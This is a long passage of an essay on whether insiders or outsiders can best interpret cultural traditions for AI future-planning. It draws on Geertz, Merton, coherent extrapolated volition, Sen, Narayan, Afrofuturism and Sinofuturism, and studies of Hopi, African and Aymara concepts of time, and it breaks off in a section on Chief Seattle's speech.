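Few planners will spend years learning a tradition as a child would, but the anthropologist Clifford Geertz set a less demanding standard. In 1967 the widow of Bronisław Malinowski, a founder of modern fieldwork, published the diary he had kept in New Guinea. In it he was rude about the people he lived with and often wished he were elsewhere. The diary scandalised anthropologists, many of whom had attributed his insight to extraordinary empathy. Geertz (1974), in *From the Native's Point of View*, concluded instead that "you don't have to be one to know one".

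Geertz distinguished experience-near concepts, which people use without effort to describe their own lives, from experience-distant ones, which specialists use. "Nirvana" is experience-near for Buddhists, as "love" is for most English speakers, while "social stratification" is experience-distant. An anthropologist who used only experience-near concepts would write about witchcraft as a witch would, and one who used only experience-distant concepts would write about it as a geometer would. Geertz's method was to connect the two kinds while moving back and forth between small details and the whole way of life. A newcomer to baseball does something similar, because understanding the game and understanding things like a catcher's mitt depend on each other.

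In Java, Geertz met a young man whose wife, the centre of his life, had suddenly died. The man greeted everyone with a set smile, apologised for his wife's absence and used mystical techniques to flatten his grief. A visitor who relied on empathy might have thought him insincere or in shock. Javanese people treated inward feeling and outward behaviour as separate realms, and their ideal was to make both refined. By looking at this ideal and the words they used for the two realms, Geertz could explain what the man was trying to do, even though this idea of the self might remain inaccessible to a foreigner.

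Geertz thought that anthropologists largely cannot perceive what other people perceive, but can find out which concepts they perceive it with. Members of a culture may be worse at this because they rarely notice that they are using concepts. In an earlier essay, which First Things' *Counting Cats in Zanzibar* discusses, he described the aim of anthropology as learning to converse with people. A foresight team could reasonably adopt that aim, since the people it talks with can tell it when it has misunderstood them. But Geertz was explaining how Javanese people already dealt with bereavement, and he could ask a bereaved man. His success is good evidence that outsiders can describe a tradition, but much weaker evidence that they can extend it.

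Two years before Geertz's essay, the sociologist Robert Merton examined claims to exclusive insight, which he thought became more common in times of social conflict. *Insiders and Outsiders* (Merton, 1972) describes two doctrines. The Insider doctrine holds that members of a group have special or sole access to some kinds of knowledge, while the Outsider doctrine holds that detachment gives people access to knowledge that members lack. Merton's main example of the Insider doctrine was the call in the United States for a "black social science".

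Merton considered both doctrines unstable because everyone belongs to many groups at once. If only black scholars can understand black Americans, the same reasoning implies that only black women can understand black women, and so on down to groups of one. Which group is used to identify a person also depends on who is asking. Geertz knew a Moroccan whose colleagues in Fez named him after Sefrou, the town where he lived. Other people in Sefrou named him after his tribe, and members of his tribe named him after a smaller branch of it.

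Merton recommended exchange between insiders and outsiders. Insiders know from daily life what a remark means and which matters are serious, though loyalty may keep them from publishing some of what they know. Outsiders may notice what insiders take for granted, but they can also spend a long time on questions that don't matter to the group. Exchange is a sensible way to describe a group, but it doesn't settle whose answer should prevail when insiders and outsiders disagree about a case that is new to both.

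### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) seems to avoid interpretation altogether. An AI would work out what humanity wants from the people themselves, so nobody would have to describe it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* summarises how CEV is supposed to work.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) starts with the wishes of individual people, in principle everyone alive. The AI then idealises those wishes by estimating what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's simplest case, a person who wants a diamond asks for box A without knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving them box B helps them more than obeying the request. CEV applies this reasoning to everything people care about.

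Next, the AI looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among people's idealised wishes without strong disagreement to counter it. It needs a lot of coherence to act, but less to block something that people would predictably regret. If it can't find coherence, it should fail visibly instead of forcing a result. Yudkowsky intended the process only as a starting point, and people's idealised wishes might include replacing it. As a safeguard, a "Last Judge" could veto the outcome.

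CEV seems to need no insider author because it would draw directly on insiders' values. An ideal version would take in a Cree speaker's sense of what is animate, even if the speaker couldn't put it into words. The AI would also learn from the people who cared about the river, even though a company's survey had no option for it.

The designers would still have to make several choices that affect whose values the AI finds, such as whether to include only living humans or also animals and digital minds. If they included only living humans, ancestors and rivers would count only as far as living people cared about them, although members of some traditions believe both have claims of their own.

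The idealisation is even harder to make neutral. The Lakota sweat-lodge builders whom Kite describes wait for a vision, and it is unclear what doing this faster would mean. "Knew more" also requires a decision about what is true. If the designers treat it as a fact that stones cannot speak, the idealised Lakota will stop believing that stones can. If the designers don't treat it as a fact, they have taken a position on a question that divides humanity. Having people grow up further together could make agreement easier to find, but partly by making them more alike.

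CEV also extrapolates people, who may leave their traditions. A Confucian who knew more and thought longer might become a Buddhist, and the AI would then act on the Buddhist's wishes. Supporters can reply that traditions matter because they matter to people, so the AI is right to follow the person. That view is respectable, but it is among those in dispute, and someone who thinks each generation holds a tradition in trust for the next could reject it. So planners might learn from CEV what today's Confucians would want after a certain kind of reflection, but not what Confucianism implies.

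People who debate AI alignment online have also worried about interference after the extrapolation is finished. Suppose an AI has correctly worked out what humanity would want, but a reviewer at the company thinks the result looks too Western and changes it to fit a personal idea of what non-Western people really want. The outcome would then depend on the judgment of an uninformed outsider, which CEV was supposed to make unnecessary.

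The reviewer would not know whether the extrapolation was correct. A Western-looking result could mean that people around the world converge on those values when they reflect, or that the designers' choices had biased the process. Designers could get some evidence by changing the idealisation and seeing how much the result changed. A reviewer who can only veto, like the Last Judge, can stop a suspicious result without knowing what people elsewhere want, but rewriting the result requires that knowledge.

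### When members extend the same values differently

Confucius and the drafters of the American constitution wrote for societies of mortal humans on one planet. They had no reason to consider minds that can be copied, or an AI more capable than any government. In machine learning, cases unlike those a system learned from are called "out of distribution." A world with such minds would be out of distribution for a Confucian as well as for an AI guided by Confucianism.

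The economist Robin Hanson makes a general version of this point in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*. He argues that people's values are detailed enough for the choices they usually face but vague about nearly everything else. He lists ten sources that people can use to extend their values, including their past actions, their intuitions about imagined choices and outcomes, the views of their associates, general principles, and theories about what caused their values. They can then fit a simple "curve" to this evidence and treat actions and intuitions that lie off it as mistakes.

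But many curves can fit the same evidence. Suppose the known cases are 0, 1 and 2, and the right answer in each is the number itself. The rule *y* = *x* fits all three, and so does *y* = *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2). At 10, the first rule gives 10 and the second gives 730. Most people would choose the first because it is simpler. However, how simple a moral rule looks depends on the concepts people use to state it, and those concepts differ between traditions.

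Jewish law provides a real case. When electric light arrived, Orthodox rabbis had to decide whether people could switch it on during the Sabbath, when kindling a fire is forbidden. Nearly all agreed that people could not switch on a bulb with a glowing filament, but for different reasons. Many held that the hot metal counted as fire. An influential minority view was that completing an electrical circuit was a form of building, which is also forbidden on the Sabbath. This disagreement made little practical difference for ordinary bulbs, but it matters more for the many devices that have no hot filament.

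People therefore have to decide which influences to keep and which to reject as errors. Hanson considers two extremes. One is to embrace every accident that shaped one's choices. The other is to treat success in natural selection as one's core value and everything else as a guess about how to achieve it. He leans towards the second because he can't find a principled stopping point between them. Few Confucians would agree with him. A commenter on the post doubts there is any fact to discover, and thinks people can apply their present values to a strange future.

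Hanson also warns against joining a community that specialises in strange futures and adopting the views of its most prestigious members, and he gives AI risk as an example. He writes that doing so is a good way to be accepted but a poor way to find out what one values. If he is right, agreement among AI planners about what humanity would want is weak evidence of what it would want, since the planners may have learned their views from one another.

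Researchers could, with little effort, explore how far a tradition leaves new questions open. They could tell a leading language model to suppose that Confucianism or the American constitution guides it and that it has become almost all-powerful, then ask how it would reinterpret the tradition's central concepts. If the answers varied widely between runs and between models, that would suggest that the texts the models learned from leave these questions open. Agreement would be harder to interpret because the models have learned from much of the same text, and researchers would need to test separately how accurately they represent any group's views. The answers would still be useful as drafts for the tradition's members to criticise.

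### One Balinese principle and two rules for digital minds

Geertz's description of Bali contains a principle that outsiders could extend. He wrote that Balinese people treat one another in public as temporary holders of lasting roles, such as king, grandmother or third-born, and that the roles matter more than the people who fill them. His simplest example is birth-order names. There are only four, so parents call their fifth child "first-born" again. They also count stillborn children, so a "first-born" may not be the oldest living child in the family.

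Suppose that a Balinese family has a digital mind trained on the letters and recordings of a dead grandmother, and that it talks and gives advice much as the grandmother did. Someone could derive either of these rules from Geertz's principle:

1. The family should give the digital mind the grandmother's title and part in family ceremonies, because the part outlasts its holder and the digital mind can now fill it.
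2. The family should never give it that title or part, because people enter the cast by being born into it, and nobody gave birth to a program.

No family can follow both rules. They differ because the first depends on the extra premise that performing a part well is enough to hold it, and the second on the extra premise that birth is necessary. Geertz gives some support to each. He wrote that the performance matters more than the performer, which favours the first rule. But stillborn children get a birth-order name without performing anything, which favours the second.

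An outsider can get this far by reasoning alone and then look for practices that bear on the missing premise. Many Balinese families consult a medium after a birth to learn which ancestor has returned in the baby. If the grandmother has come back as a great-granddaughter, the digital mind is claiming to be someone who is already alive in the family. Balinese Hindus also have a day for blessing metal objects, traditionally daggers and other weapons, and many now make offerings for their cars and computers. They can therefore honour a machine without giving it a relative's title.

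These practices make the second rule the better guess. They don't establish whether a machine that talks like the grandmother is more like a computer or a relative, because no one has had to decide. The family, its priest or the village's customary council could decide that, and another village might decide differently.

The principle itself may also be wrong. Unni Wikan, a Norwegian anthropologist who worked in northern Bali in the 1980s, argued that the people she knew felt grief and anger intensely as individuals and worked hard to hide them. If she was right, Geertz mistook public composure for a Balinese theory of what a person is, and both rules rest on his mistake. Wikan was also an outsider, so a team that wanted to use either account would do well to show it to Balinese readers before deriving rules from it.

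## The view that the line between insiders and outsiders is misdrawn

Two Balinese villages could decide differently about the digital grandmother, and both decisions would be Balinese. Some critics conclude from cases like this that the dispute over insiders and outsiders is misconceived, because both sides tend to assume that a people has one view and that everyone knows who belongs to it. Merton had already objected that each person belongs to many groups. Other critics add that traditions contain opposing ideas and keep taking in new ones, and that the members who get to describe a tradition are seldom typical.

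### Asian values and the stolen sheep

At the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna, several Asian governments stressed how much their values differed from Western ones. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". The best-known champion of "Asian values" was Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister until 1990. In this view, Asians care more about order and discipline than Westerners do, so political liberties matter less in Asia. These officials were insiders extending their traditions to the modern state.

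In his lecture *Human Rights and Asian Values*, the Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1997) first objected to treating Asia as a unit. About 60% of the world's people lived there, and he argued that expecting them to share a set of values reflected a European perspective. Lee Kuan Yew sometimes narrowed the claim of shared values to Korea, Japan, China and Vietnam, but Sen found even Japan hard to generalize about. His almanac listed 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists among 124 million Japanese, so many people must have been both.

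Sen then looked for ideas of freedom in Asian traditions. Nobody in ancient times held the modern idea of equal freedom for all, so he split it into two claims, that freedom matters for the people who count and that everyone counts. Aristotle accepted the first claim but excluded women and slaves. Kautilya, an Indian royal adviser of the same century, also valued freedom only for the upper classes. The emperor Ashoka went further in the third century BC. Horrified by the slaughter in his conquest of Kalinga, he had inscriptions carved across India that asked people to respect one another's sects, and he extended this tolerance to the forest tribes. In the 1590s, while the Inquisition was active in Europe, the Mughal emperor Akbar ordered that no one should suffer interference over religion.

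Confucius matters most here because authoritarian readings of Asian values rely on him. A governor once boasted to him of a man so upright that he had denounced his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replied that among his people fathers and sons cover up for each other, and that this is integrity. So loyalty to family and obedience to the state, both central to Asian values, can conflict. Suppose a household AI in Singapore notices that the father is evading tax. A designer who had learned about Asian values from the Chinese spokesman might have the AI report him, while one who had read the sheep story might have it keep quiet. Neither designer could be sure, because Confucius was talking about sons, and his reply may not apply to a household AI.

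Sen's examples refute the claim that freedom is foreign to Asia. They are much weaker evidence of how widely Asians valued it, since Ashoka and Akbar were emperors. Akbar's tolerance also had limits, since his orders on religious tolerance would also have forced a Hindu woman who left home for a Muslim lover to return to her father's family. Two traditions can contain the same ideas but weigh them differently, and those weights matter a great deal to someone deciding how much AI surveillance people would accept. Sen granted in a 1996 essay published by the Carnegie Council, *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values*, that comparisons based on real history could show such differences.

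Neither man was simply an insider. Sen grew up in Bengal and quoted Confucius from a translation by Simon Leys, a Belgian. Lee went to English-language schools, studied law at Cambridge and learned Mandarin as an adult.

### Who decides what is essential

Governments that appealed to Asian values could pick the parts of a tradition that suited them. The philosopher Uma Narayan, who grew up in India, explained how such picking works in an essay reprinted in *Dossier 26* (2004), published by the network Women Living Under Muslim Laws. She criticises what she calls the "package picture of cultures", which treats each culture as separate, with sharp boundaries and its own contents. In her view, people draw those boundaries for political reasons and redraw them over time.

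Narayan's main example is female circumcision in Sierra Leone. It used to follow elaborate initiation rites and training, but people gave up nearly all of these because they no longer had the time, money or social arrangements for them. Many still regarded the cutting itself as crucial to preserving tradition. Narayan calls this selective labelling, in which powerful members of a culture describe the changes they like as compatible with it and the changes they dislike as betrayal. The changes they resist are often ones that would help women.

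A planner could use this idea as a test. If a village council accepts mobile phones and online banking but says that an AI tutor for girls would destroy the culture, the council probably objects to educating girls. The test can mislead, though, because a community that has already lost most of a practice may have good reason to protect what remains more firmly.

Narayan also gives a reason to be careful about checking descriptions of a culture with its members. British officials called Indian culture spiritual to suggest that Indians were unready to govern themselves. Many Indian nationalists accepted the description and treated it as proof of their culture's superiority. If an outsider had later asked them whether India was especially spiritual, they would have said yes, partly because of what the British had said.

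Outsiders still have to learn what members think. Narayan says that a Western feminist accused of imposing Western values on India can reply that some Indian feminists make the same judgement. But the Western feminist has to know their analyses to say so, and use her own judgement where they disagree. An outsider can find a member who supports almost any position, so one member's support is weak evidence for it.

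### Two philosophers named Táíwò

Two philosophers in the United States have nearly the same name. Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, of Cornell University, writes about where ideas come from and whose they become, while Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò, of Georgetown University, writes about which people get to speak.

The Cornell philosopher Táíwò opposes scholars who want to purge African thought of whatever came with colonial rule in *Against Decolonisation* (2023), an excerpt from his 2022 book of the same name. He thinks this purge condescends to the Africans who examined European ideas and chose some of them, and that adoption can make such ideas fully African. Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, condemned colonialism but remained a Catholic, took inspiration from John Stuart Mill, and translated Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* into Swahili. Mill had worked for the East India Company for decades and wrote in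 *On Liberty* that despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", so Nyerere adopted an ideal of self-government that Mill would have withheld from many colonised peoples.

The philosopher Tsenay Serequeberhan takes the opposite view of such borrowing. He criticises Léopold Sédar Senghor, the poet who became Senegal's first president, for calling colonisation a "necessary evil" from which good could come. Serequeberhan attributes this view to a colonial education that taught Senghor to measure Africa by European standards. Táíwò answers that in the same passage Senghor complains that the colonised were "deprived of the freedom to choose" which European contributions suited them. Serequeberhan and Táíwò disagree about whether a choice made after a colonial education can be the chooser's own. Serequeberhan is right that schools shape what people want. But most scholars who criticise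 colonial thinking also went through European-style universities, so a strict version of his argument would discount their judgement too.

The Cornell philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò adds in a Times Higher Education interview (*Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò*) that African returnees led the Christian missions that brought modernity to West Africa in the early nineteenth century, and that colonial rulers later subverted it. Táíwò considers the prevailing negative view of colonialism justified, as George Hull (2023) points out in his review, *A decolonisation that dare not speak its name*.

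This argument applies to the African governments whose AI strategies put growth first. If Táíwò is right, a minister in Kigali who wants rapid growth holds an African conception of the future as much as a diviner does, though it doesn't follow that most Rwandans share the minister's conception. An outsider who set those strategies aside and turned to proverbs for something more authentic would then be overlooking an African view.

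In his 2020 essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the Georgetown philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò takes up that problem of who is typical. He describes a call with Helen, a freelance journalist who offered to give him a story because he is Black and she is not. Neither had grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. If he had, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together. His parents entered the United States under a law that favoured skilled workers, and their advantages helped him towards a university career. He contrasts the roughly 112,000 Nigerian-Americans with advanced degrees with the 82 million Nigerians who live on less than a dollar a day.

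He defines elite capture as control of a group's political agenda and resources by its most advantaged members. Deferring to whichever member is present makes this worse, because the advantages that got that person into the room also make them unlike the people they are supposed to represent. An AI company in San Francisco that wants a Nigerian view will probably ask a Nigerian engineer on its staff. The engineer passed the exams, got the visa and works in English, and most Nigerians have done none of these things. The Hawaiʻi workshops on kinship and AI had a milder form of this problem. Many participants worked in universities, though they said plainly that they did not speak for their communities.

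The essay is still sympathetic to standpoint theory and accepts that deference is often better than what came before it, but it objects that people who defer stop asking who is missing. Its example of a better approach is Flint, Michigan, where the water supply was switched in 2014 and residents noticed within a month that their tap water smelled and had changed colour. State officials insisted that it was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents recruited scientists with laboratories, handed out test kits to neighbours and proved the officials wrong. A foresight team could copy the way residents helped decide what to investigate, but it could not settle a question such as what a people owes its ancestors with laboratory tests, as the residents could with lead.

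### Africanfuturism and Afrofuturism

A dispute among Black writers shows how the line between insiders and outsiders can move. Mark Dery, a white American critic, coined "Afrofuturism" in 1993 for fiction and art that connect African-American concerns with technology and the future. Around 2018 the Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor decided the word didn't fit her work and coined "Africanfuturism". She usually illustrates the difference with the film *Black Panther*, in which Wakanda, a hidden and technologically advanced African kingdom, sets up its first outpost in Oakland, California. She says that in an Africanfuturist version the outpost would be in a neighbouring African country.

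The film's African-American director looks like an insider compared with most of Hollywood, but partly like an outsider compared with a novelist in Lagos. In WPR's *‘Africanfuturism’ and dreaming of bigger, bolder African futures*, an interview with Okorafor and the Nigerian literary scholar Ainehi Edoro, Edoro says that from one angle Wakanda is the West "acted out by Black bodies", because its power comes from weapons and a mined metal. She doesn't blame the film for this, but she thinks problems start when people expect it to cover every Black experience.

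Okorafor grew up near Chicago, so her distinction can't simply be between people from Africa and people from America. Her definition, quoted by Jamee Pritchard in *Slow Digest*, requires that the work be rooted in Africa "first and foremost" and says that people of African descent predominantly write it. The South African novelist Mohale Mashigo (2018) draws a narrower line, arguing that Afrofuturism "is not for Africans living in Africa". In a passage read out in TORCH's *Afrofuturism*, an Oxford conversation, she says that Africans "actually live on this continent", whereas others use it as a costume or a stage. If insiders must live in Africa, Okorafor is an outsider too. Literary Hub's *Africa Has Always Been Sci-Fi* raises the reverse case of *District 9*, a major African science fiction film whose white South African director would be an insider by upbringing but not by descent.

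The distinction still reflects real differences between the stories. In Okorafor's novel *Lagoon*, aliens arrive off Lagos, and the story stays there instead of moving to New York. Many African novels include masquerades, in which ancestors appear in elaborate costumes. Edoro describes these as figures of the future as well as the past, because the living expect to join the ancestors. This is in tension with the Kenyan philosopher John Mbiti's well-known claim that traditional African thought has almost no distant future. Other differences are harder to attribute to a continent. Okorafor objects to Wakanda being a monarchy, as plenty of Americans would, yet *The Rape of Shavi*, a 1983 novel by the Nigerian writer Buchi Emecheta, imagines an African utopia with a king whom any child may correct.

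Hope Wabuke (2020), in *Afrofuturism, Africanfuturism, and the Language of Black Speculative Literature*, reads Emecheta's book as Africanfuturist, though it was written long before the word existed, and thinks some works are both Afrofuturist and Africanfuturist. She suggests calling all of these works "Black Speculative Literature". She traces part of that phrase to Robert Heinlein, a white American novelist whose racism she condemns, but still uses it. Táíwò of Cornell defends this kind of adoption.

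### Sinofuturism

Sinofuturism, the idea that China is where the future is already happening, began outside China. The Institute of Network Cultures' *China-pilled Fever Dreams and Non-linear Temporality* (2025) traces it to the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a British group of theorists, and to Nick Land's 1994 line "Neo-China arrives from the future". Another member, the musician Kode9, named it. Virginia Conn's *Sinofuturism and Chinese Science Fiction* contrasts it with Afrofuturism because Western observers mostly applied the idea to Chinese people, who did not develop it themselves.

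Gabriele de Seta argues in *Sinofuturism as Inverse Orientalism* that Sinofuturism repeats an old error in reverse. Earlier Western writers treated China as stuck in the past and Sinofuturists treat it as living in the future, but neither group treats Chinese people as contemporaries who face the same present. Sinofuturism may therefore reveal more about Western fears of decline than about what Chinese people hope for.

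Artists of Chinese descent then took it up. Lawrence Lek's 2016 video essay, *Sinofuturism (1839-2046 AD)*, compares the way people portray AI with the way they portray China's technological development. Lek embraces seven stereotypes of Chinese society, including copying, studying, gaming and labour, instead of denying them. People also apply several of them to AI, which learns by copying and works without rest. According to On Screen Today's *Sino-Futurism*, Lek was born in Frankfurt and spent his childhood in Hong Kong, Singapore and London. He is partly an insider, though his video draws largely on what outsiders say about China.

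Other writers changed the idea more. Dino Ge Zhang looks for a Chinese future among the outcasts on the edges of cities such as Wuhan and finds little hope there. The philosopher Yuk Hui denies that technology is one universal thing that cultures have in different amounts, and he wants a Chinese philosophy of technology alongside the European one. Conn reports in *Photographesomenonic Sinofuturism(s)* that Hui sees the 540 robots that danced in unison at China's 2016 Spring Festival gala as an example of European modernity extended to China. By the Cornell Táíwò's reasoning, the dance might equally show Chinese people making that modernity their own.

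This uptake was limited. Conn (2021), in *Immediate Pasts and Soon-to-be Futures*, cites Yunying Huang's finding that in 2020 a search for the term in Chinese returned only two results, a workshop and a conversation. One of the three people in the conversation was de Seta, who worked in Norway. In 2025, most discussion of Sinofuturism still came from people outside China. A planner would be wrong to cite it as the Chinese view of the future, but outsiders such as Conn and de Seta were among those who explained why.

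### Unequal mixing

Defenders of insider authority can accept that all cultures are mixed but reply that they mixed on unequal terms. Nyerere had to learn English to read Mill, but no British prime minister had to learn Swahili to read him. Land's sentence about China spread much more widely than anything from the Chinese workshop. Wabuke notes that Dery's founding essay on Black science fiction left out Emecheta and other African novelists, an omission much like those Sardar found in futurists' reading lists. If anyone may interpret any tradition, the people who already have the most readers will be the ones whose interpretations spread.

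The critics' arguments are also easy to misuse. A company could say that Confucianism contains many views, so the company's staff may choose among them, or that local representatives belong to an elite, so it needn't consult any. Neither conclusion follows, because Narayan's outsider has to study what members say, and the Georgetown Táíwò wants institutions to answer to people who are not yet included in their discussions. A team in San Francisco is also an elite, and it has less in common with a farmer in Kano than the Nigerian engineer does.

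The critics concede that membership matters. Sen allows that Asian countries might share some values, such as greater support for aged parents, and Okorafor still expects people of African descent to write most Africanfuturism. But they reject treating membership as a substitute for finding out what people think. They can add that leaders use the line between insiders and outsiders against their own people. A Singaporean who wanted more political freedom in the 1990s was as Asian as Lee, and calling the demand Western was a way to avoid answering it.

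Which danger is greater depends on who invokes culture and against whom. When a government tells its own citizens that their wishes are foreign, the line between insiders and outsiders does harm, and the critics have the better case. Planning for advanced AI is mostly in the opposite situation, because a few American companies and the circles around them do most of the talking. Defenders therefore have good reason to insist on the line when anyone decides who takes part. But the line doesn't determine how many cultures to count, and that number can change a decision. Okorafor, Mashigo and the minister in Kigali would also use a single seat for Africa to say different things.

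## What past accounts of other peoples' time and future got right and wrong

The three positions lead to different expectations about who will misdescribe how a people sees the future. If only members can describe it, outsiders' accounts should mostly fail. If outsiders can learn a tradition, those who know the language and check their work with speakers should do well. If the line between insiders and outsiders is misdrawn, insiders should also fail when they describe a large and varied population as one people. Scholars have checked a handful of accounts closely enough to compare them with these expectations. Most of these accounts are well known because somebody got something wrong, so they can show how outsiders err but not how often.

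### Hopi words for time

About 5,000 people in northeastern Arizona speak Hopi. The most famous account of how they think about time came from Benjamin Lee Whorf, a fire prevention engineer who studied linguistics at Yale in the 1930s. In *An American Indian Model of the Universe*, Whorf denied that someone who knew only Hopi would think of time as flowing evenly out of the future, through the present and into the past. He wrote that after long study he had found "no words, grammatical forms, constructions" or expressions in Hopi that referred directly to what English speakers call time.

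Whorf based this on Hopi grammar. Hopi verbs can take the ending *-ni*, which an English speaker would probably call a future tense. Whorf thought it marked expectation instead, since it can also appear in sentences about the past, such as "I was going to smile". He also noticed that English speakers count days like objects, as in "three days", while he thought a Hopi speaker would say something like "on the third day". He inferred that Hopi people see a new day as the same daylight returning, not as another item in a row.

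Most of Whorf's material came from one man, Ernest Naquayouma, a Hopi speaker who lived in Manhattan. Whorf made a short trip to the reservation in 1938 and died in 1941. Popular writers then turned his claim into the cruder one that the Hopi have no concept of time. Some of these writers, who were mainly interested in physics, used the Hopi as Capra used mystics, and thought that lacking this concept would help Hopi people understand Einstein.

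Two German scholars, Gipper and his student Ekkehart Malotki, eventually did the fieldwork. Gipper's *Is There a Linguistic Relativity Principle?* re-examined Whorf's example with new material from the Hopi reservation. Malotki spent four years researching there and published *Hopi Time* in 1983. The 667-page book contains hundreds of sentences from Hopi speakers, many of them from ordinary talk. Speakers counted the days of a ceremony, used the same word, *ep*, for "there" and "then", and could remark that the sun was moving slowly when time seemed long. They had also tracked dates with knotted strings and notched sticks. One reviewer, quoted on Northern Arizona University's *Hopi Time* page, called Malotki's case "devastating" and noted that Whorf had presented his ideas without any Hopi sentences.

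Malotki's book refuted the popular claim, but some linguists think it didn't fully address Whorf's own. John Lucy stressed that Whorf had written "what we call 'time'", which suggests that he thought the Hopi had a different concept of time, not that they had none. Leanne Hinton objected to some of Malotki's translations. A Hopi expression that literally means "three repetitions" becomes "three times" in English, and the translator may then count it as an expression about time. The linguist Bernard Comrie found the book devastating but still doubted that *-ni* was a future tense, so Whorf may have been right about that ending.

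The two outsiders may have erred in opposite directions. If Hinton is right, Malotki sometimes read his own categories into Hopi, as defenders of insiders predict outsiders will. Whorf expected a deep difference and overstated it. A planner who has often heard that other cultures don't think like Californians could easily make Whorf's mistake.

Whorf's claim lasted for almost fifty years partly because linguists lacked the data to check it. An early review of Malotki's book, also called *Hopi Time*, notes that there had been no other adequate body of Hopi data. Any Hopi speaker could have supplied a counterexample, but few linguists asked. Malotki, an outsider who spent years with speakers, then corrected most of the mistake. His work is good support for the view that outsiders can learn to describe a tradition, and it fits Davidson's remark that Whorf managed to explain Hopi in English.

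### An African time with almost no future

Most people would consider the Kenyan scholar John Mbiti an insider, since he was an Anglican priest and a native speaker of Kikamba, the Akamba language. In *African Religions and Philosophy* (1969), he wrote that for Africans time has "a long past, a present, and virtually no future". He placed events that are neither happening now nor certain to happen soon in what he called "No-time". His claim about time is hard to reconcile with the masquerades in African novels.

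His main evidence came from two neighbouring Kenyan languages, Kikamba and Gikuyu. He found three future verb forms, which covered about six months, or two years at most. He had first developed the idea in a doctoral thesis on how the Akamba understood Christian teaching about the end of the world, where it would matter a great deal if people could not think about a distant event. The book extended the idea to the whole continent.

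Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian philosopher, replied in 1975 with evidence from Akan, his own language. Òkè (2005), in *From an African Ontology to an African Epistemology*, summarises Gyekye as objecting that the claim is false of the Akan, who have a concept of the future, and that Mbiti generalised too hastily from a small part of Africa. Akan has an ordinary word for the future, *daakye*. Gyekye and the Kenyan philosopher D. A. Masolo also argued that people who believe in an infinite God can't consistently deny the future. Òkè doubts this, since people could believe that the distant future exists for God but that humans know nothing about it.

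Òkè, a Nigerian philosopher, also points out that many Africans plant cash crops, follow rules of inheritance and struggle to get an education. A cocoa tree takes three to five years to bear a good crop, so a farmer who plants one is thinking past Mbiti's limit. What people do is a better test of whether they think ahead than the verb forms they use, since Japanese people plan for the future even though their language has no future tense.

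Gyekye's evidence shows that growing up in one African society gave Mbiti no special insight into another thousands of miles away, though it doesn't settle whether he was right about the Akamba. A defender of the insider view can reply that Mbiti was an outsider to the Akan and that an Akan insider corrected him. That is a fair reply, but it means that who counts as an insider depends on how broadly the group is defined, as critics of the distinction say. Merton would have predicted this problem, because Mbiti was a Kamba, a Kenyan and an African at once, and his readers treated being African as his qualification.

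Òkè rejects Mbiti's generalisation but then makes a similar one, writing of the "general laxity of Africans about time" and blaming it for much of the continent's poverty, without measuring either. Lauer (2013) criticises the broader proposal that African ideas of time hold back economic development, which she traces to Mbiti. Mbiti's account could also affect planning directly, since a foresight team that believed it might decide that people in Accra would gain nothing from a workshop on the year 2075.

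### The Aymara past in front

Whorf and Mbiti both used a language's grammar as evidence of how its speakers thought about time. Researchers studying Aymara tried to avoid this weakness by looking at speakers' gestures as well as their words.

In Aymara, *nayra* means both front and past, and *qhipa* means both back and future. These words alone are weak evidence that Aymara speakers picture the past in front of them. In English, Monday comes before Tuesday, and "before" can also mean "in front of", but English speakers don't picture the past that way. The word relates one day to the other, regardless of which way the speaker is facing. Aymara might work in the same way, or its speakers might use an old metaphor without thinking about it.

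*Language and Time* (Miller, 2006) reports that Rafael Núñez, a cognitive scientist, filmed 20 hours of conversation with 30 Aymara volunteers. Manuel Mamani, a Chilean scholar of Aymara descent, helped with the research. *With the Future Behind Them* (2006), by Núñez and the linguist Eve Sweetser, compares the volunteers' words with their gestures. When speakers talked about the past, they tended to move their hands forward, reaching further out for more distant times. When they talked about the future, they pointed or waved back over their shoulders. These gestures place the past in relation to the speaker's own body, so they ruled out the "Monday before Tuesday" reading, in which events are ordered only relative to each other.

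The linguist David McNeill told Miller that the Aymara seem to equate time with sources of knowledge, so that the known past lies in view. Aymara grammar fits this idea because speakers have to mark whether they witnessed an event or only heard about it. But this also makes the gestures harder to interpret, as Arendsen points out in a blog post about the study. A speaker who gestures forward could be picturing something he saw, and the gesture would then be more about eyesight than time.

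The pattern was clearest among older volunteers who spoke little Spanish, while those fluent in Spanish tended to put the future in front, as Spanish speakers do. An AI company that designed a calendar for "the Aymara" with the future at the back would probably annoy many younger users. Arendsen relays two further criticisms, that other languages sometimes put the past in front too and that the finding wasn't new. Juan de Dios Yapita, an Aymara linguist, had described it with an American anthropologist in 1981.

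That earlier description strengthens the case because an Aymara scholar and two foreign researchers reached the same conclusion 25 years apart, and the second study added a kind of evidence that the first didn't have. *The tangle of space and time in human cognition*, a later review by Núñez and Cooperrider, finds that people in many cultures use space to think about time, but the directions differ. The Yupno of Papua New Guinea, for example, point uphill for the future.

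Núñez and Sweetser's study is the clearest success for the view that outsiders can describe a tradition, but the success is modest because they described only where 30 people placed the future, not what those people hoped it would bring.

### Chief Seattle's environmental speech

Chief Seattle led the Duwamish and Suquamish peoples of Puget Sound when the United States bought their land in the 1850s. Many people know him for a speech or letter that asks how anyone can buy or sell the sky and mentions buffalo that white men have shot from trains. *Thus Spoke Chief Seattle* (Clark, 1985) points out that Seattle lived west of the Cascade Mountains all his life, so he never saw a railway and may never have seen a buffalo.

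Clark, who worked at the US National Archives, searched federal records and the president's papers for the letter and found no trace of it. The official record of the January 1855 treaty council contains only two short statements by Seattle. In them he calls the governor a father, promises friendship and asks for a steady supply of medicine from a doctor who was present.

The speech passed through several hands before it became environmental:

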